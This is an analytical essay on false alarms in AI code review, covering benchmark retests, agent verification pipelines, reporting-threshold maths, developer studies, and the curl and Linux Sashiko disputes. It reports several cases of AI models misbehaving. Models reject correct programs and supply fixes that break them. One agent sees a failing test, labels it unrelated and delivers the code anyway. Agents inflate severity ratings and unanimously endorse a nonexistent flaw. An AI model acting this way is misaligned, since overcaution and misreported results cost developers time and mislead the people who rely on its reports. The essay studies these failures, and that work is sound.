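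The retest also shows that the filter depends on working tests. When the MBPP checks were not run, as in Jin and Chen's published code, the filter accepted 19 buggy programs that models had rightly rejected, compared with 11 when the checks ran. At least five of the 62 reversals also relied on generated inputs that were in the wrong format.

### Giving the reviewer results or the power to run code

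A simpler approach is to run the program first and show the model the results. Farrag extended the explain-and-fix prompt with a list of the requirement's examples, showing for each one the program's output, the expected output and whether the two matched. False rejection fell by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). With his corrected labels, the fall was 0.4 points, and the interval included zero.

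The results changed the model's verdict on correct programs from rejecting to accepting in 96 cases, and from accepting to rejecting in 57. A passed example proves only that the program handles that input, so it doesn't rule out a fault the model reports elsewhere. Even if `mean([1, 2, 3])` returns 2 as expected, an empty list may still crash the function.

More complete test results may help more. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which five of six models rejected fewer acceptable repairs when they saw the official test results, and two then judged every repair correctly. But official test results largely establish whether a repair is acceptable before the review begins.

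An agent that can run code could choose the relevant test. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 HumanEval programs with the explain-and-fix prompt and permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). GPT-6 Luna, a chat model from the same company, rejected 16.8% of them without any tools. Because the two models differ, this comparison can't isolate the effect of running code.

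The tool may have helped so little because Codex rarely used it to run the program under review. The logs show that Codex used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of them, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that. It ran the program as submitted in only one. All 171 reviews ended in a rejection, so Codex seems to have decided first and then used Python to test its fix. A working fix doesn't show that the original was broken, since both may be correct.

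A prompt could tell the agent to run the unchanged program on the supposed failing input and compare the output with the requirement before it writes a fix. Farrag settled disputed labels in much the same way but did not test this instruction on the agent.

Much real code is hard to run in isolation, so *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) trains a model to judge findings by comparing versions of the code instead of running it. If a finding is true, repairing the fault should make the finding false, while editing an unrelated function should leave it true. For example, if the finding is that a function fails to check for a missing value, adding the check should make the finding false. If the function already had the check, the finding was false from the start.

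The system scores a finding on the original code and again after a targeted repair, an unrelated edit, and harmless changes such as renaming a variable. It uses the differences between the scores to estimate whether the finding is valid. It distinguished defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, which is well short of reliable. The scores also come from a trained model that reads the code without running it, and the training relied on pairs of programs whose defects researchers had already confirmed by running them.

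### When every reviewer agrees and is wrong

An example from security research clearly shows the risk of relying on agreement. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes a month of using teams of agents to search for flaws in widely used software. In an early campaign, he used more than 80 agents on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. They reported a *padding oracle*, a flaw in which a program's responses to altered messages help an attacker decrypt them.

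The agents unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. Agarwal puts their number at more than 80 in some places and at ten dedicated reviewers in others. An agent with no memory of the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values in the two cases with a wrong key, so an attacker would have learned nothing from them.

All the reviewers wrongly assumed that OpenSSL would recover the real key from an altered message if the message had valid padding (the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length). It would recover a wrong key, which would fail a later check, so the result would look the same as for a message with invalid padding. Adding more reviewers with the same assumption could not have exposed the error.

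In the earlier example, 8 real and 12 false candidates would go through two verification steps, each of which keeps 90% of real findings and 25% of false ones. If the steps are independent, about 6.5 real and 0.75 false findings remain. If the second step makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes nothing more, and three false findings remain. Reviewers built on the same model would probably produce a result between these two.

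Agarwal then changed the procedure to make the checks less alike. Some agents argue that a candidate is a real flaw while others try to disprove it. At the first stage, the agents trying to disprove it see the claim but not the argument for it, so they don't adopt the argument's assumptions. A model from another company then criticises the remaining candidates. A test must confirm each flaw before it is reported.

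Three agents reading the specification for wolfSSL, another encryption library, all got the order of some bytes wrong. An agent with fresh context, which had not seen their reasoning, caught the mistake. The model from another company removed only about five candidates that had passed the earlier checks, but in one project it also found mistakes in 3 of 19 repairs that agents from the first model family had approved.

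Over the whole month, the checks removed about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. In two later projects that used the settled procedure, they removed 25 of 30. The checks were strict, but these figures don't establish their accuracy, because Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected candidates were real. He also did not test the parts of the procedure separately, and he selected the targets and overrode some decisions himself.

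At least one rejected candidate was real. Agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colours in images, because they thought an attacker would need to deliver a file of at least 174 megabytes. Their only job was to refute findings, so they had no reason to look for a smaller file. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack practical, found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. The flaw later received an official security identifier.

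Tests can also mislead. One program meant to demonstrate a leak in wolfSSL detected a value it had calculated itself, so it appeared to confirm a flaw it had never measured. Agarwal added a rule that a demonstration must measure the behaviour of the software under test, not its own.

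## What false alarms cost and how much a reviewer should report

Every check that removes false alarms from a report also removes some real faults. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed fault.

### When a finding is worth reporting

Suppose that a finding is real with probability *p*, that catching a real fault is worth *B*, and that a false alarm costs *C*. On average, reporting the finding gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it pays when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives

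$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a false alarm costs as much as a real finding is worth, the threshold is one half.

Suppose a style checker's correct remark about a confusing name saves later readers 2 minutes, and a wrong one wastes 6 minutes of the programmer's time. The checker should report a remark only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, since 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. In a security review, catching a real flaw before release might save 60 hours of emergency work, while ruling out a false alarm takes 3 hours. The threshold is then 3/(60 + 3), or about 5%, so the reviewer should report a suspected flaw even if it is probably a false alarm.

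This threshold applies to each finding, so it isn't a target for overall precision. If a security reviewer reports three findings that are 6%, 40% and 90% likely to be real, its expected precision is about 45%, even though the most doubtful finding barely meets the threshold. A style checker with 80% precision might still report some remarks that aren't worth reporting.

Trębacz gives a version of the rule that separates the cost of checking a finding, *V*, from any further damage a false alarm does, such as lost trust. Someone has to check the finding whether it is real or not, so the threshold becomes

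$$p > \frac{C+V}{B+C}$$

If *V* is greater than *B*, the threshold is above 1, so the finding isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly true. This is the argument against reporting nitpicks, such as Trębacz's example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

The rule depends on a good estimate of *p*, and a model's own confidence may not be one. In Lu and colleagues' system, filtering comments by the scores the reviewers gave them removed few false alarms. The rule also treats each finding separately, although the twentieth false alarm may do more harm than the first if it makes the developer stop reading.

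### What developers do with a machine review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a machine review helps the person who reads it. The researchers planted faults in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. A third of the reviews were written from scratch, a third started from a GPT-4 review, and a third started from a review that listed exactly the planted faults, which the researchers presented as machine-written.

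| | No machine review | GPT-4's review | List of all planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported more issues but no more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the extra issues people found on their own averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. GPT-4 therefore added mostly minor issues. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect on finding the planted faults, because its margin of error ranges from about halving the odds of finding one to about doubling them.

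GPT-4's reviews may also have drawn developers' attention away from the faults it missed. The reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers found few others. GPT-4 missed, for example, a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. In total, developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from nothing. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine review only after the person has submitted their own, but they did not test this.

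The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the reviews saved developers time or slowed them down. Even the reviews that listed only the planted faults, and so contained no false alarms, didn't save time, because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Better precision alone may therefore not make reviewing faster, though it could make the same time more productive.

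Dismissing a comment can be much quicker when a tool fits into people's normal work. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave a tool to 59 reviewers at Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and Ubisoft (a game company). The tool used GPT-4o to write suggested review comments and then filter them. Over six weeks, the reviewers judged about 1,600 comments on 587 patches, or proposed code changes.

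Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6% and 20.5%, respectively, as useful tips, and neither accepted nor valued the remaining three quarters or so. But handling the comments took a median of only 43 seconds per patch. At about 2.7 comments per patch, that is roughly three and a half minutes of reviewers' time per accepted comment, or more if some patches took much longer than the median. Many teams would consider that worthwhile, and 23 of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey said they would keep using the tool at least sometimes.

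The tool's accepted comments seem to have been about as useful as human ones. At Ubisoft, 74% of them led to a change in the code, compared with 73% of human comments. But reviewers were least likely to accept comments about how the code behaved, which could prevent the most harm. They accepted only about 5% of these, compared with about 18% of comments that suggested restructuring the code.

### Fixes that break working code

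A false alarm does more harm if someone acts on it. When the models in Farrag's study rejected programs that had passed his audit, they supplied 406 fixes. He ran the programs' tests on these fixes. Fifty failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% of the fixes broke an apparently working program. Most of the fixes that did not run had changed the function's name or the type of value it returned, which a developer would notice quickly.

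Some of those 406 fixes were for programs that turned out to have real faults. Leaving these out raises the failure rate to 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Of the fixes for buggy programs, 93.1% passed the tests, and 85.1% did so on the two strongest sets of tests. A model's success at fixing buggy code is therefore weak evidence that it can safely edit correct code.

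In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue tested what happens when an agent acts on a code review that no person has checked. One agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the review. For 15 tasks, the code already passed every test before the review, but the reviewer still reported issues in eight of them. In six, it asked for more tests, and in the other two it raised what Imbue considers real issues or possible edge cases. After the third agent acted on the reviews, one of the 15 programs no longer passed its tests.

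A valid finding can also cause such damage. In one of Imbue's examples, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser read colours, and the reviewer reasonably asked for tests. Claude Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet detected the failure, classified it as unrelated to its changes and delivered the code.

Long explanations made this worse. Another review found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given only a summary, Sonnet changed four lines and left the test score at 16 out of 17. Given the full explanations, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with full explanations and 19 with summaries. For Opus, the averages were 11 and 9.

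Imbue then changed the repair prompt to let the agent skip any issue it wasn't confident about. This removed Sonnet's worst failures and made little difference to Opus. A repair prompt can thus allow the model to do nothing, much as a review prompt can allow the answer "none".

### Whether the extra alarms are worth the fixes

Farrag's results make it possible to compare the cost of an explain-and-fix prompt with what it provides. He projects these results for 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, using his corrected labels:

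| | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes for buggy programs that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The longer prompt adds about 2.0 false rejections and yields 9.2 working fixes. If each false rejection wastes 20 minutes, the extra ones waste 40 minutes, so the prompt saves time overall if each fix saves more than about four minutes. The number of extra false rejections rises to 3.4 if programs that fail only at the limits of a number type count as correct, and to 4.9 with the labels from before the final corrections. With 4.9 extra false rejections, each fix would have to save about 11 minutes.

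The tradeoff is much worse when faults are rare. If only one of 100 programs has a bug, the same rates give about 2.2 extra false rejections and 0.9 working fixes. For the tradeoff to be worthwhile, each fix would have to do more than twice as much good as a false rejection does harm.

These estimates assume that a developer checks each fix before using it. The 28.9% failure rate suggests that about 1.5 of the 5.3 wrongly rejected programs would break if a team applied every fix automatically. Farrag did not time any developers, and his programs were short functions with written requirements, so a team would need its own figures for the minutes saved and lost.

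### Security reports to curl

The rule assumes that whoever decides to report a finding takes the harm of a false alarm into account. Someone who sends a doubtful security report to an open-source project may earn a reward if the flaw is real, but the project's developers are the ones who spend time checking a false report. With a language model, writing such a report takes almost no effort.

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay such rewards through a "bug bounty". According to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Removing the slop would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%, so slop can't fully explain the low rate.

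Curl tried to discourage these reports before it ended its bounty at the start of 2026. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Agarwal notes that in March 2026 HackerOne, which handles security reports for many projects, paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had increased submissions beyond what reviewers could handle.

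The quality of the reports curl received then recovered quickly. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. But the number of reports had doubled. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026).

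Higher precision therefore didn't reduce the work. In early 2025, curl received two reports a week, of which 5% were genuine, so about 1.9 a week were not vulnerabilities. It now receives seven a week, of which 15% are genuine, so about six are not vulnerabilities. Many of these describe ordinary bugs, so they aren't worthless, but someone still has to read them. In October 2026, with its main developers overloaded, curl moved reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker in the hope that more people would help. When the time for checking is fixed, a project may have to turn away reports that would be worth reading if it had more people.

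Two scans by Anthropic's tools show how much the number of false alarms depends on the claim in each report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) described a scan with the company's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent hours on the list and confirmed one, of low severity. Three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

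In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision is 91% if any real problem counts, and 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The completely wrong report proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg considered leaving the program if later findings were equally trivial. He also complains about the length of AI-written reports, which makes even correct ones more work to check.

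However, the same scanner had already helped an Anthropic employee find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though Stenberg considers the necessary conditions hard to meet. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. One such discovery could justify checking many minor reports, so a low rate of confirmed vulnerabilities isn't enough to decide whether a scanner is worth using.

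### OpenAI's choice of precision

OpenAI accepts some missed bugs in its code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz argues that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and then its ability to find bugs doesn't matter. This amounts to setting *C* high, because a false alarm today may also make developers ignore a real finding later.

The company makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Automated checks during training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz considers it acceptable for them to be oversensitive. No developer has to read their false alarms, so each one does much less harm. She warns against using one checker for both purposes, since a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker may become overly cautious.

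Authors change their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Reviews with no comments are therefore common, unlike in the early tests of ChatGPT.

The 52.7% can't be compared directly with the acceptance rates at Mozilla and Ubisoft, because reviewers there decided whether to pass on a comment before the author saw it. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. Trębacz doesn't report how many real bugs the reviewer misses because of its emphasis on precision, so we can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI chose the best balance.

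### The dispute over Linux's Sashiko

Linux kernel developers have argued publicly about how many false alarms are acceptable. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (March 2026) announced a reviewer that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine patches sent to several of the kernel's mailing lists. In a test, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. Gushchin had no figure for false alarms, but from reading Sashiko's reviews he judged that it was "rarely dead wrong", though it sometimes raised too many minor issues.

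Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory management code, replied that Sashiko was useful and had found bugs in his own work. He thought it got quite a bit wrong, though, and wanted fewer false alarms before it sent reviews by email. But Andrew Morton, who leads that part of the kernel, soon proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*.

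Morton defended the idea with a count of authors' replies, which Stoakes quotes. In 22 cases the author said the patch needed changes, in 2 the author said it didn't, and in 1 the reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 reports had not yet received a reply. If none of those led to changes, the success rate would be between 55% and 63%, which is still high.

But Morton was counting whole reviews, and *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports Stoakes's objection that the rate for individual comments was worse. The two rates can differ greatly. If every review had three comments, each with an independent 26% chance of being right, about 60% of reviews would identify at least one real problem, but the author would still have to check roughly three false or useless comments for each good one.

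A correct finding can also burden a patch's author with a bug they didn't cause. Bexelbie sorted 466 of Sashiko's findings by topic and found that about 9% concerned bugs that existed before the patch. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up an average of 28% of the text. Fixing such a bug helps the kernel, but the patch's author may feel obliged to do the work. Bexelbie didn't check whether the findings were correct.

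The two sides also value bugs and time differently. In an exchange that Morton (2026) quotes, Stoakes objected to a tool that was half noise and suggested waiting until it was right more than 90% of the time. A month later, a graphics developer estimated that Sashiko was right about half the time, and added that even its mistakes helped by making people question their assumptions. Morton answered that avoiding bugs in Linux was so important that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%". Morton's position is reasonable if a missed kernel bug does far more harm than a false alarm. Stoakes's is reasonable if maintainers have no spare time, because false alarms then take time away from reviewing other patches.

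False alarms could also add bugs. In *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026), a reader of LWN's article, pointed out that developers may change correct code in response to a convincing but false comment. Another reader replied that this seemed rare, since he had never seen Sashiko wrongly insist that something was a bug. Farrag's broken fixes show that the concern is realistic, but nobody in the exchange had measured how often it happens in the kernel. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) described a milder case, in which Sashiko correctly found a problem but proposed confusing solutions that misled him for a while. He also found that rejecting false alarms often taught him something, though he could see why someone short of time would disagree.

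One of Sashiko's developers proposed a compromise in which authors would have to address critical and high-severity concerns, but not everything the model raises. This fits the reporting rule, since a serious bug is worth checking even when it is less likely to be real. But it works only if the severity ratings are accurate, and models tend to set them too high. In Agarwal's search for security flaws, agents assigned to challenge the severity scores lowered them in 8 of 9 cases.
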